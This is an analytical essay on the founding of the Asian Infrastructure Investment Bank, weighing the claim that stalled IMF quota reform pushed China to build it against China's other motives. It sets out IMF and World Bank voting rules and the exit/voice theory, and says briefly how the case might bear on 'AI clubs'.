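# The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank as a response to exclusion from IMF and World Bank governance, and what it suggests about AI clubs

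## How votes are shared in the IMF and World Bank, and how the new bank was founded

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) is a development bank in Beijing that lends mainly for infrastructure in Asia, such as power, transport and water. China proposed it in 2013. Governments own it, and its charter entitled 57 of them, including several close allies of the United States, to join as founders. A rising state that cannot get the votes it wants in an existing institution can keep bargaining inside it, accept the votes it has, or build an institution of its own. China did some of each. Other states may face similar choices over artificial intelligence if a limited group of states (an "AI club") sets the rules for advanced AI and controls access to its benefits. How far China's experience applies to states outside such a club depends on China's position in the IMF and World Bank, which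 can be measured largely by its share of the votes.

### Quotas, shares and votes

The two older institutions, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, are often called the Bretton Woods institutions after the site of the 1944 conference that designed them. The IMF monitors its members' economic policies, gives technical advice, and lends to countries that are struggling to pay for imports or service their debts. It pays out these loans in stages and attaches conditions, according to *The International Monetary Fund* (2022), a US Congressional Research Service brief. The World Bank finances economic development in low- and middle-income countries. Votes in both institutions depend mostly on money.

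The IMF assigns each member a quota, a financial stake measured in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), the Fund's own unit of account. According to the IMF's guiding principles for quota reform (2026), a member's quota fixes what it must pay in, largely determines its votes, guides how much it can borrow, and sets its share when the Fund issues new SDRs. Under certain types of loan, for example, a member can normally borrow up to 145% of its quota in a year.

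Each member has an equal number of "basic votes", plus one vote for every SDR 100,000 of quota. Basic votes once stood at 250 per member, the figure that Beijing Review (2010) gave. The current rule sets them at 5.502% of all votes, which the members share equally. If V is the total number of votes, N the number of members and Q a member's quota in SDRs, then:

votes = (0.05502 × V) / N + Q / 100,000

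The US quota of SDR 82,994.2 million yields 829,942 votes. In April 2017 the United States had 831,407 votes, so only about 1,465 were basic votes. For the Pacific state of Tuvalu, basic votes made up about 740 of its 756 votes in 2015. Because basic votes slightly favour small states, the US share of votes is about a percentage point lower than its share of quotas. The Congressional Research Service's 2022 brief gives the quota share, 17.43%, as US voting power.

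The IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2015) records the position on 30 April 2015, two months before governments signed the AIIB's charter:

| Member | Votes | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 421,962 | 16.74% |
| Japan | 157,023 | 6.23% |
| Germany | 146,393 | 5.81% |
| France | 108,123 | 4.29% |
| United Kingdom | 108,123 | 4.29% |
| China | 95,997 | 3.81% |

China was by then the world's second-largest economy. Belgium and the Netherlands together had 99,152 votes, slightly more than China.

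Most IMF decisions, including loans, need only a simple majority of votes cast. Bigger ones need a special majority of 70% or 85% of the total voting power. The 85% threshold applies to issuing new SDRs, expelling a member, changing quotas and amending the Fund's founding articles, among other decisions, and an amendment also needs the consent of three-fifths of the members. Any member or group with more than 15% of the total votes can therefore block these decisions. The United States, with 16.74%, was the only member with such a veto on its own. Germany, France, Britain and Italy had about 17.5% together, enough to block a decision jointly. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, the large emerging economies that press jointly for reform, had only 11.0% between them, which was not enough.

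A veto lets a member block decisions, so it is less useful to a member that wants something done. Political scientists measure voting power with an index that counts how often one member's votes turn a losing coalition into a winning one. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites work by Leech from 2002, which found that US power at the Fund is much greater than the US share of votes. Leech also found that the US index falls steeply as the required majority rises, and that the 85% rule severely limits the Fund's ability to make decisions. At that threshold, a proposal needs support from nearly every member, including the United States.

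Quota shares therefore change slowly. The Fund holds a General Review of Quotas at least every five years. The members' governors vote on any change, and national governments must then formally accept it, which in the United States requires approval by Congress. Congress did not approve the December 2010 reform, which gave China more votes, until December 2015. By April 2017 China's voting share had risen to 6.09%, just behind Japan's 6.16%, according to the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017). The US share was 16.53%, still enough to block a quota change. In December 2023, governors holding 92.86% of the votes backed a 50% increase in all quotas, which left members' relative shares unchanged (IMF, 2023). In April 2026 Lawder and Shalal reported that Congress had still not approved the increase.

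The World Bank has a different obstacle. Votes there depend mainly on how many shares a member holds, and when the Bank raises new capital, each member has a "pre-emptive right" to buy enough of the new shares to keep its old percentage. One country's percentage can rise only if others let theirs fall. Vestergaard and Wade, who interviewed directors and staff about successive voting reviews since 2008, conclude that this right lets any shareholder veto a cut in its own percentage. They also describe US resistance to a meaningful increase in China's votes, and Japan's determination not to be overtaken by China. Even if Congress had not been an obstacle, China would have had to persuade many governments to accept a smaller percentage.

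### Under-representation is not exclusion

China was a member of the IMF and World Bank, and its complaint was under-representation, meaning that it had fewer votes than its economic weight would suggest. An excluded country has no membership, and so no votes, no right to borrow and no part in the discussion. Describing the AIIB as an outsider's response can blur this difference. China was a founding member of the IMF in 1945, and the government in Beijing took over the seat in 1980. In 2015 China had its own director on the IMF's executive board, which runs the Fund day to day, while most members shared one. A single director cast the votes of fifteen countries, including Armenia and Ukraine. China has also borrowed from the World Bank. In October 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, welcomed the planned end of the Bank's lending to China as "an important milestone", according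 to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* (2026).

How under-represented China was depends on the measure. Most developing countries' output is larger when adjusted for local prices than when converted at market exchange rates. The IMF's 2010 quota tables blended the two, with 60% of the weight on market rates. Trade and currency reserves give different results again. In a 2003 comparison, which the 2025 voting paper also cites, Rapkin and Strand set quotas against several economic indicators, including output, trade and reserves. They found East Asian countries significantly under-represented, particularly Japan, South Korea and China. Under-representation does not by itself predict what a government will do, since South Korea became a founding member of the AIIB and Japan stayed out. There is little dispute that a gap exists. The IMF's 2026 principles call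 for quota changes that "reduce representation gaps", although members still disagree about whether the formula agreed in 2008 is adequate.

The distinction also affects what a dissatisfied state can do. An under-represented member has votes to trade, staff who know the institution from inside, and something to lose by leaving. China started a new bank while continuing to ask for more votes in the old ones. A state with no seat in an AI club would lack that bargaining position, which is a reason to be cautious about applying China's case to AI clubs.

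### How a development bank turns capital into loans

China proposed a multilateral development bank, which is owned by many governments and borrows on financial markets to lend for development. The bank's charter, the *Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2015), set its capital at $100 billion, divided into a million shares of $100,000 each. Only one-fifth of that, $20 billion, is paid-in capital, which members pay upfront, normally in five instalments. The other $80 billion is callable capital, which members promise to pay if the bank needs it to meet its liabilities.

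A country that subscribes to 1,000 shares takes on $100 million of capital. It pays $20 million in five instalments of $4 million and stays liable for the other $80 million. If the bank needed $8 billion to repay its creditors and every member had taken up its full allotment, it would have to call the same 10% of each member's callable capital, and this country would owe another $8 million. Its liability ends when it has paid for its shares in full. China's subscription is about $29.8 billion, of which roughly $6 billion is paid in.

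The promise of callable capital is useful even if governments never have to pay it. Investors accept a low rate of interest on the bank's bonds because they know that governments back them. The bank lends the proceeds to governments and companies, many of which would pay more if they borrowed for themselves, and charges enough to cover its costs and risks. As borrowers repay, it lends again. Callable capital doesn't reassure investors if the government that promised it is in financial trouble, so a development bank has a financial reason, as well as any diplomatic one, to seek rich and creditworthy members.

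The charter also limits the bank's outstanding loans, guarantees and equity investments to the total of its subscribed capital, reserves and retained earnings. The governors can raise this limit by a three-quarters majority vote, to at most two and a half times that total. Even at the basic limit, $20 billion of government cash can support about $100 billion of lending.

The AIIB finances projects and was never a substitute for the IMF's crisis lending. Its function is closest to that of the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank (ADB), the Manila-based lender in which Japan and the United States are the leading shareholders. Frustration over votes at the IMF helped to produce, or at least preceded, an institution that does the World Bank's kind of work.

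### From proposal to opening, 2009 to 2016

The idea for the bank came up at least twenty months before IMF members agreed on the reform package that later stalled. In April 2009 the vice-chairman of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a government think tank, proposed an Asian infrastructure investment bank at the Boao Forum, an annual conference on the Chinese island of Hainan. The financial crisis was at its height, and the proposal was partly about finding a better use for China's large foreign currency reserves.

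The proposal became Chinese government policy in October 2013, when President Xi Jinping announced it during a visit to Indonesia. The Congressional Research Service's *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB)*, a March 2017 brief, places the announcement at that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Bali. In June 2014 China proposed doubling the planned capital from $50 billion to $100 billion. On 24 October 2014 China and twenty other Asian states signed a memorandum of understanding in Beijing that set out general principles for the bank. Indonesia signed a month later, under a new government.

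China gave other states until 31 March 2015 to apply as founders. Britain applied that month, against American advice, and Germany, France, Italy, South Korea and Australia followed. The chief negotiators settled the charter over five meetings, finishing in Singapore on 22 May 2015. They attached a report of shared understandings to guide later interpretation. Fifty of the 57 prospective founders signed the charter in Beijing on 29 June 2015, and the other seven signed later. At the signing, China was due to provide 30.34% of the capital and hold 26.06% of the votes, according to Global Trade Review's *AIIB launches with China behind the wheel*.

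The charter entered into force on 25 December 2015. This required ratification by at least ten states holding half of the initial subscriptions, and the seventeen that had ratified by then held 50.1%. The bank opened on 16 January 2016 and elected Jin Liqun, a former Chinese vice-minister of finance and ADB vice-president, as its first president. The delayed IMF reform took effect ten days later. Different accounts date the bank's founding to 2013, 2014, 2015 or 2016. The choice matters for claims about cause and effect, because the decision to build the bank came while the IMF reform was stuck, but the bank opened after Congress had approved the reform.

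Membership was open to any member of the World Bank or the ADB. The United States could have applied, and has not joined.

### The bank in late 2026

The AIIB now has 111 approved members, though five or six of them have yet to complete the domestic steps for full membership. Zou Jiayi became president in January 2026 and set out the bank's priorities in September at its eleventh annual meeting, in Doha.

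Published totals for the AIIB's lending differ mostly because they come from different dates. ChinaFile's *China-Led Development Bank Careful to Cooperate with Critics* (2016) put the first batch of projects, in June 2016, at $509 million. By January 2017 the Congressional Research Service counted nine projects and $1.7 billion. For late September 2026, *AIIB annual meeting eyes greater development impact, innovation* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives more than $79 billion for over 400 projects in 43 economies. Xinhua's Chinese-language report from the day before gives "nearly" $80 billion, which is the same figure rounded up. Another total dated September 2026, almost $70 billion for some 350 projects, is probably an older count that someone has redated, since both numbers are lower. All the recent totals are approvals. Borrowers have received less, because a bank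 pays out an infrastructure loan over years as the work proceeds.

Zou told Ren and Zhou (2026), in *AIIB to boost infrastructure connectivity via scaled-up financing*, that she aims to double annual approvals to about $20 billion by 2030. That implies approvals of about $10 billion a year now, compared with an average of $7 billion to $8 billion since the bank opened. The bank has also expanded beyond Asian construction projects. In 2026 it approved its first project in South Africa, and it guaranteed Pakistan's first "panda bond", a bond that a foreign borrower issues in China in Chinese currency. The bank has the top AAA credit rating, and Cheng (2026), in *AIIB targets climate adaptation and local currency financing*, reported in August that it was heading for a record year of fundraising. If approvals reach $20 billion a year, outstanding loans could in time approach the charter's basic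 limit, and the governors would have to decide whether to raise the limit or put in more capital.

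## The case that blocked IMF reform led China to found the bank

In the spring of 2015, while American allies were applying to join the new bank, several prominent Americans blamed Congress for the bank's existence. They argued that China had asked for more votes in the IMF and the other members had agreed, but Congress would not let the agreement take effect, so China set up an institution that did not need Congress's approval. Ben Bernanke, who had chaired the Federal Reserve until 2014, made the argument most bluntly in Hong Kong that June. "The U.S. Congress is largely at fault for all that's happening," he said, according to a report that MarketPulse carried. Whether he was right depends partly on what the agreement offered China and whether anyone could have bypassed Congress.

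### What IMF members agreed in 2010

Finance ministers and central bank governors from the Group of 20 (G20), a forum of large economies, agreed on the outline in South Korea in October 2010. The IMF's governors approved the full package that December.

The reform doubled the Fund's quotas, from about SDR 238.5 billion to SDR 477 billion, or about $659 billion by the IMF's later conversion. Much of the increase would replace money that members had already promised to lend through the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), a standby credit line of about $514 billion from 38 countries. Members would cut those promises as their quotas rose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2015), the US quota would rise from $58.5 billion to $115.2 billion and the US promise to the NAB would fall from $95.9 billion to $39.1 billion, leaving the total at about $154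 billion.

Members agreed to raise some quotas more than others, which moved about 6% of all quotas and votes, mostly from Europe, to emerging and developing countries. The ten largest shareholders would include Brazil, Russia, India and China, according to the IMF's *Questions and Answers* on the deal. China would move from sixth place to third. Beijing Review pointed out that China's economy had already been the world's third largest in 2009.

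The package also changed the executive board. The five members with the largest quotas had each appointed a director, and the other members had elected the remaining 19. Under the reform, members would elect all 24 directors, and the advanced European countries would give up two seats. This part of the package required amending the Fund's founding articles.

The IMF's voting tables show what China gained. Since each SDR 100,000 of quota carries one vote, they can also be used to calculate its quota:

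| China | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | about SDR 9.5 billion | about SDR 30.5 billion |
| Share of all quotas | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| Share of all votes | 3.81% (April 2015) | 6.09% (April 2017) |
| Share of world output, at market exchange rates | about 9% (2010) | about 15% (2016) |

China's quota more than tripled, but its economy grew so fast during the five-year wait for the reform that the increase did little more than stop the gap between its share of quotas and its share of world output from widening. Its quota share was a little over two-fifths of its output share both in 2010 and after the reform. The IMF's quota formula also counts things other than output, so nobody expected the two shares to match.

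### Why no coalition could pass it without Congress

To take effect, the quota increase needed the consent of members holding at least 70% of quotas. The board amendment needed the acceptance of three-fifths of the membership (113 of 188 countries), holding 85% of the votes. The quota increase was also conditional on the board amendment coming into force, according to the IMF's *Historic Quota and Governance Reforms Become Effective* (2016).

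The United States had 16.74% of the votes, and the other 187 members together had 83.26%. Reform required 85%, so it could not pass without the United States even if China won over every other government in the Fund.

The quota increase could have taken effect without the United States if it had not been linked to the board amendment. It needed countries with 70% of quotas, and countries other than the United States held about 82%. If they had gone ahead while the US quota stayed the same, the American share would have fallen from nearly 18% to about 10%, and the United States would have lost its veto. But removing the link would probably have needed American consent too, since changing quotas takes 85% of the votes.

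Other governments did look for a way to proceed without American approval. Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees US policy towards the IMF, told a hearing in March 2015 that the G20 had given the United States until the end of 2014 to approve the deal. After that, the Fund would consider its options. Its board began studying them in January 2015 but had found no way to replace the American votes by the time Congress acted.

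The delay also held up any further reform. Members had planned to bring the next General Review of Quotas forward to January 2014. They put it on hold while they waited for the 2010 package, then set a new deadline of January 2015 and missed that as well, according to the IMF's *Press Release No. 15/20*. So China could not get the votes it had won or make progress on asking for more.

### Why Congress took until December 2015

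Some delay was normal. The governors had approved an earlier reform in April 2008, but by June 2010 only 78 countries with 74.4% of the votes had accepted its voting amendment, the IMF reported at the time. Members promised to make "best efforts" to finish the 2010 package by October 2012, according to the IMF (2010).

The Obama administration was also slow. The Congressional Research Service lists requests for approval in the president's budgets for fiscal years 2014, 2015 and 2016, the earliest of which went to Congress in 2013, after the target date had passed. In spring 2014 the Senate put the reform into a bill to help Ukraine, but supporters had to drop the reform before the bill could pass. By March 2015 Waters counted four failed attempts.

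The objections were mostly about money and bailouts. At a March 2015 hearing (House Committee on Financial Services, *The Annual Testimony of the Secretary of the Treasury*, 2015), Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, complained that Congress had authorised a $100 billion credit line in 2009 and that the administration now wanted to turn $63 billion of it into permanent capital. He expected the Fund to spend it on rescuing indebted European countries such as Greece. Supporters replied that the reform would not raise the total US commitment. That was true, but Huizenga had a point too, because the reform would replace a credit line that could lapse with a permanent quota. Other opponents thought the Fund already had enough money. Some doubted that emerging economies shared the values of the existing institutions, and expected that giving them more votes would lead to policies that rich countries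 liked less.

When Congress finally approved the reform in December 2015, as part of a large spending bill, most of its conditions were about bailouts. The Treasury had to certify that it had taken all necessary steps to end an IMF rule, introduced for Greece in 2010, that allowed very large loans to countries with doubtful debts if a default might spread. The American director at the Fund had to consult Congress before approving large loans. The US contribution to the NAB would expire in 2022 unless Congress renewed it. None of the conditions that the Congressional Research Service lists concerns China or its votes. This suggests that Congress was not mainly trying to limit China's influence, though the effect on China was the same. The People's Bank of China's *The PBC Welcomes the Ratification by the U.S. Congress* dates the approval to 18 December and refers to a "protracted delay".

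### Lew, Bernanke and the analysts

The most senior official to make the argument was Jack Lew, the US Treasury Secretary, who testified at the March 2015 hearing five days after Britain had applied to join the Chinese bank. In his written statement, *Testimony of Secretary Lew before the House Financial Services Committee*, he called reform critical, "especially as others are establishing new and parallel financial institutions", and said it would help persuade emerging economies to stay "anchored" in the system that the United States had designed. He was more direct in person. "It's not an accident that emerging economies are looking other places," he told the committee, as reported by Lange and Miedema (2015) for Reuters. He said they were frustrated that the United States had stalled "a very mild and reasonable set of reforms".

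Lew added that the United States was now the only country standing in the way, and that even the countries due to lose votes were criticising it. Republicans had opposed the reform partly because they thought it would weaken American influence, but in Waters's view refusing it had weakened that influence. As evidence she named the AIIB and the Shanghai-based New Development Bank, which Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa had agreed to found in 2014.

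The argument was common outside government. David Dollar, an economist who had run the World Bank's office in Beijing, made it at the start of Brookings' *Lessons for the AIIB from the experience of the World Bank*. Readers who wondered why China wanted a new bank should "look no further", he wrote, than its concern that the existing institutions were changing too slowly. He found it ironic that China was offering more money to institutions dominated by the United States, which could not agree to let them expand. China was also frustrated, he added, after years of arguing that the World Bank should concentrate more on infrastructure and growth.

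Robert Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also saw more than one cause. In the interview *A Bank Too Far?* (Albert and Kahn), he described the bank as an attempt to build infrastructure better that "also exposes" Chinese frustration, including frustration over the stalled IMF reform. The Atlantic Council's *Exit, or Voice?* (2015) went further and claimed that observers could have foreseen such a bank in 2010, when the governors agreed to the reform package. That seems too strong, because China had just won what it asked for, and predicting the bank would have meant predicting that Congress would delay the deal for years.

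These people are well informed, but most were trying to get a vote through Congress, and warning that China would otherwise build rival institutions could help persuade reluctant legislators. None of them cites a Chinese document or a conversation in which an official gives the stalled reform as the reason for the bank. In the same Hong Kong appearance, Bernanke also called the bank a prestige project and advised China to concentrate on domestic reform, according to FinanceAsia's *Bernanke dubs AIIB, renminbi push symbolic*. If China wanted the bank for prestige, it might have founded it even with more votes at the IMF.

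### The argument step by step

Put together, the case has four premises:

1. Grievance: China had far fewer votes than the size of its economy would suggest.
2. Failed voice: China asked for more votes through the normal channels and won an agreement, which a single legislature then blocked.
3. Means: China had the money and the partners to build an alternative.
4. Exit: A state with a serious grievance, no remedy inside an institution and the means to act outside it will take at least some of its business elsewhere.

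The grievance is well documented and predates the 2010 package. For *China's Multi-Front Institutional Strategies in International Development Finance*, Wang and Sampson (2022) compared Chinese speeches at World Bank and ADB meetings from the 1990s to 2021 and interviewed current and former staff. They found that China's World Bank governor called in 2005 for both the Bank and the IMF to give developing countries a greater role in decisions, and they found similar complaints in later years.

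China's position was no better at the ADB, where it had 5.5% of the votes in 2015, compared with 12.8% for Japan and 12.7% for the United States. By convention, the ADB's president is always Japanese. These figures support the general argument that China founded the bank because it lacked influence in existing institutions, since the ADB already did the kind of lending China chose to enter. But they weaken the narrower argument that Congress's delay was the cause. The 2010 package covered only the IMF, so China would still have had 5.5% of the votes at the ADB if Congress had passed it on time.

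It is also hard to dispute that voice had failed by 2015, given the 85% rule. It is less clear that it had failed by October 2013, when Xi Jinping announced the bank. The reform package was then a year past its target date, and the administration had first put it in a budget request only that year. The failure of the Ukraine bill, the G20's deadline and the missed review all came later. Chinese leaders may well have expected the reform to stall. But the stalled reform explains why China expanded the plan in 2014 and pressed on with it better than it explains the original idea, which a Chinese think tank had floated in 2009.

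Wang and Sampson raise another doubt by pointing out that a dissatisfied member can do more than complain. It can vote against proposals, threaten to withdraw its business, or start new activities inside the institution. China used some of these methods over other grievances. In the mid-2000s, for instance, it threatened to stop borrowing from the World Bank because of the Bank's strict anti-corruption investigations. But when it wanted more votes, it mostly made speeches. Wang and Sampson think this is because one member's gain in votes is another's loss, so pressure from inside achieves little. On that view, China had not tried everything before it built a bank, though the untried methods would probably not have worked.

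China had the means to found the bank. Wang and Sampson write that within about 25 years it went from the World Bank's largest borrower to the world's largest sovereign lender for development projects abroad. It had to pay only about $6 billion in cash for its AIIB shares. No single outsider could hold up the bank's charter as Congress had held up the IMF package.

The story is weakest in explaining why China used its means to found a development bank. Scott Morris's *When It Comes to the AIIB, US Focus Should Be the MDBs* (Center for Global Development, 2015) calls the IMF story "almost certainly wrong" because the IMF is not a development bank. Someone who accepts the story could answer that a development bank was an alternative China could afford. The IMF had about $1.23 trillion to lend in 2015, counting quotas and credit lines, and a credible replacement would have needed money on that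 scale. A development bank can start with $20 billion in cash and borrow the rest. This answer is plausible, but it changes the claim, because the blocked reform would then explain why China wanted its own institution, and the cost would explain which kind it chose.

We cannot know whether China would still have founded the AIIB if Congress had been more cooperative, and sources differ in how much they claim. The National Interest's *International Organizations and Congressional Recalcitrance* calls it "impossible to say" what China would have done if the older institutions had changed, but still attributes a large part of China's motivation to their outdated governance. GlobalCapital's *Proliferating MDBs find politics a developing challenge* says China's leaders would probably not have formed the AIIB if the World Bank had given them a bigger role. That claim is about the World Bank, where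 Congress was one of several obstacles to a bigger role for China.

### Exit, voice and competitive regime creation

The terms "exit" and "voice" come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with a firm or an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could leave. In its simplest form, the idea predicts that members will leave once complaining has failed. China, however, kept its seat at the IMF, the World Bank and the ADB, and went on asking for more votes.

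*Contested multilateralism*, by the political scientists Morse and Keohane (2014), has a closer description. It examines what happens when states use one international institution to challenge another. States can move an issue to an existing body that suits them better or create a new one, which the paper calls competitive regime creation. States that do so may withdraw only part of their support from the old institution.

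Their account starts with a group of states that cannot change an institution from inside. If the group has no outside option, meaning nothing useful it could do elsewhere, the institution stays as it is. If it has one and can credibly threaten to use it, the institution should normally adapt, because it stands to lose authority. A rival becomes possible when the institution's other members don't believe the threat, so the dissatisfied states have to carry it out. It also becomes possible when the other members believe the threat but a veto player, someone whose agreement the change requires, blocks the change.

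The AIIB could have come about either way. Congress had the power to block IMF reform, but it may also be that few people in Washington believed, before 2014, that China could get a large multilateral bank going. The account also predicts that founders of a rival institution will choose membership or voting rules that favour them. When governments signed the AIIB's charter, China was due to hold about 26% of the votes, nearly seven times its share at the IMF at the time.

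A good fit is weaker evidence than it may seem, however, because Morse and Keohane say their framework describes such cases but does not explain them. Their conditions only make a rival institution "possible", so meeting them does not show that blocked reform produced the AIIB. The conditions also require the new institution's rules to conflict with the old ones or significantly modify them, and how far the AIIB's rules do so is disputed.

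Their framework does help to separate the argument that China gave up on reform and founded its own bank instead from the argument that it founded the bank partly to get reform. Wang (2015), in *The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*, took the second view, writing that China's new institutions were in part "designed to stimulate reform" of the older system. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling*, which uses development finance as a case, gives the reasoning. States that merely threaten to go elsewhere are easy to ignore. Building a rival institution uses up money and goodwill, so a group that does it shows that it is serious, which can restart stalled negotiations.

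If China was bargaining in this way, we would expect it to have kept asking for IMF votes while it built the bank, and it did. On 17 April 2015, two days after the list of prospective founders reached 57, the vice-minister of finance, Zhu Guangyao, was in Washington urging Congress to ratify the reform. But China did not slow down once Congress approved the reform, and the AIIB's charter came into force a week later. By then dozens of governments had committed capital to the bank, and abandoning it would have been embarrassing and expensive whatever China's original motive.

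## The case that China would have founded the bank anyway

Lew told Congress that the stalled IMF reform was sending emerging economies elsewhere. Three weeks later, James Roberts, a research fellow at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, called this fear-mongering. In *Would China Have Launched the AIIB If Congress Had Approved IMF Reforms?*, Roberts (2015) argued that it would have, because China had long financed infrastructure in developing countries to benefit its own elites. If China also wanted influence at the expense of the United States and Japan, he argued, a link with IMF reform was even less plausible.

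Roberts had as much of a stake in the argument as Lew, since he opposed the reform that Lew was trying to pass. He also goes too far in concluding that the bank had "nothing to do with" the reform, because a government that wants more influence will probably resent being refused it. But the case doesn't depend on that conclusion, since China may well have been frustrated and still have had enough other reasons to found a bank, and the IMF reform would not have removed those reasons.

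### The reform that Congress did pass

Scott Morris of the Center for Global Development points out that Congress approved a separate voting reform for the World Bank in 2012, which is a stronger argument than the point that the IMF is not a development bank. World Bank members had agreed on the reform in April 2010, with American support, and it made China the third-largest shareholder, behind the United States and Japan and ahead of Germany, Britain and France (Chin and Gallagher, *China and the Global Economic Order*, 2025).

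The IMF and the World Bank agreed on reforms in the same year, and Congress approved the World Bank's but held up the IMF's, which comes close to a natural experiment. If the blocked reform had driven China to build an alternative, the obvious choice would have been an alternative to the IMF. China instead built an alternative to the World Bank, where its promotion had gone through the year before Xi Jinping announced the new bank. Morris adds that China was still one of the World Bank's largest borrowers, and that being both a large shareholder and a large borrower arguably gave it a unique degree of influence there.

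Third place gave China less influence than it might seem, however. Even now China has only about 6% of the World Bank's votes, according to Chin and Gallagher, and an American has always run the institution. A Chinese official could have welcomed the 2012 approval and still thought that the World Bank belonged to other countries.

Morris also holds the United States partly responsible. China and other emerging economies had asked for years for more capital at the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank (ADB) so that both could lend more for infrastructure. The United States opposed them, and the increases it did support in 2010 fell short of demand. On this account, American policy helped bring about the AIIB by limiting the older banks' capital, and that limit would have remained even if Congress had passed the IMF reform.

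### China's other reasons

The idea of the bank is older than the 2010 package. *The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank: Multilateralism on the Silk Road* (Callaghan and Hubbard 2016) reports that a Chinese think tank raised it at the Boao Forum in April 2009 as one of several remedies for the financial crisis. The speaker also wanted the United States to link its debt to inflation, to protect large holders such as China, and wanted Asian countries to replace the dollar with the IMF's Special Drawing Rights as a reserve currency. The bank was meant to earn more on Asian savings than American bonds did, and to create demand for equipment and raw materials through its projects. These proposals responded to complaints about the dollar rather than about IMF votes.

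The 2009 proposal, though, was for a different kind of bank, a commercial lender that would compete with the ADB to make development finance more efficient. For four years, hardly anyone outside the think tank discussed it. The proposal shows where the idea came from but not why Xi took it up in 2013. Several other motives could explain that.

China's foreign currency reserves, the largest in the world, explain how it could afford the bank more than why it wanted one. Much of the money earned little in dollar assets, but a bank of this size could not have solved that problem. In a 2021 speech, Jin Liqun, the AIIB's first president, cited the usual figure of $3 trillion for the reserves. (The newsletter Pekingnologist (2021) translated the speech in *Jin Liqun, President of AIIB, speaks on AIIB, India, Belt & Road*.) China's cash contribution to the bank is about $6 billion, or 0.2% of that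 sum, and its full subscription is about 1%. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary cites its author's earlier argument that rising reserves were putting emerging economies in a position to compete with the IMF, and that Chinese lending was already an alternative to the World Bank's.

Asia needed far more infrastructure than the existing banks could finance. Callaghan and Hubbard cite an estimate of $776 billion a year up to 2020. In *U.S. Allies Split with Washington, Bank with China*, a brief for a commission that advises Congress, Snell (2015) reports that the ADB put the need at $8 trillion over a decade and expected to make only about $13 billion a year in new loans, less than 2% of the annual need. These figures measure what Asia should build, which is not the same as a shortage of loans, and Snell asks how many of the projects were "bankable", meaning sound enough for a bank to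 finance. The AIIB's current approvals of about $10 billion a year would not fill the gap either. China was not alone in trying to fill it. In 2007 a United Nations agency encouraged India to champion a $300 billion infrastructure vehicle, and in 2011 Malaysia led the creation of a regional fund under the ADB, with about $476 million.

China was also frustrated with what the World Bank was lending for, and extra votes at the IMF would not have fixed that. In 1999 its finance minister, Xiang Huaicheng, told the Bank's annual meeting that economic development had to come before solutions to poverty and social problems, and noted the growing emphasis on social lending. In 2015, according to the Atlantic Council, vice-minister Zhu Guangyao described the AIIB as partly a response to the World Bank's turn towards social development in the early 2000s.

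Winning work for Chinese companies is a more awkward motive, and Chinese officials play it down. After years of overinvestment, China had more industrial capacity than its own economy could use. Alice de Jonge, in *Perspectives on the emerging role of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2017), considers overseas projects the obvious outlet and the AIIB a strategic vehicle for them, but concedes there may be no direct evidence that China shapes the bank around its domestic priorities. Asked about this in an October 2015 interview, Jin said that the Chinese economy should absorb its own overcapacity and that companies from any country could bid for the bank's contracts (transcript in Brookings Institution, *Building Asia's New Bank*, 2015). Chinese companies often win open bidding, so they could expect some of the work. But China's own loans to Africa reserved 70% of contracts for approved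 Chinese companies, according to a Brookings analysis that Snell quotes. If contracts had been the main aim, China would have done better to lend the money itself.

The evidence for the Belt and Road Initiative is better. This is China's programme of transport, energy and trade links across Asia and on to Europe and Africa. Xi announced the overland part in Kazakhstan in September 2013 and the maritime part in Indonesia the following month, on the same visit in which he announced the bank. According to The Asan Forum's *What to Make of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*, he had also proposed a multilateral development bank in Central Asia, so within a few weeks he had proposed a bank alongside each half of the programme. Callaghan and Hubbard note that he later told officials, as chair of China's leading economic policy group, that the AIIB's "primary task" was to provide capital for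 the programme. But Jin said in Washington that the bank was not exclusively for the Belt and Road and belonged to all 57 founders. Both men may have been right, since Xi was describing what China wanted from the bank and Jin what the other members had agreed to.

China did not need a multilateral bank to pay for the Belt and Road. By Jin's account, its two big state lenders, the China Development Bank and the Export-Import Bank of China, already had overseas assets of $500 billion, more than the combined resources of the multilateral development banks. China also set up a $40 billion Silk Road fund. Callaghan and Hubbard think the multilateral form appealed to China because some neighbours were wary of Chinese money. For example, a railway from China to India has to cross Myanmar, where large Chinese-funded projects had gone badly, and Vietnam distrusted China's strategic intentions. Such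 governments might accept a loan from a bank they partly owned even if they would refuse one from Beijing.

The last motive is the wish to lead. In his 2021 speech, Jin said China had achieved three goals through the AIIB: it was the largest shareholder, a Chinese citizen was president, and the headquarters were in Beijing. He said the United States had managed all three at the World Bank, but no leading shareholder had done so at a new institution since. Japan provides the president of the ADB but had to accept a headquarters in Manila. The New Development Bank, which China was setting up with Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa (the BRICS group), could not satisfy this wish because its five founders have equal shares and its first president was Indian. In a paper for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, Jason Kirk describes the AIIB as a step beyond the New Development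 Bank, an initiative that China would lead.

The IMF reform gave China about 6% of the Fund's votes, but it did not offer China the top job, the headquarters or a veto, and no reform under discussion did. This may be the best reason to think that the reform would not have stopped China from founding the bank.

### Why new development banks are easier to start than new IMFs

A theory by the political scientist Phillip Lipscy helps explain why China's ambitions, and perhaps its frustrations, ended up in development lending. Lipscy's *Explaining Institutional Change* (2015) starts with an analogy to companies. Some markets are easy to enter and others tend towards monopoly, and the same is true of the work that international institutions do.

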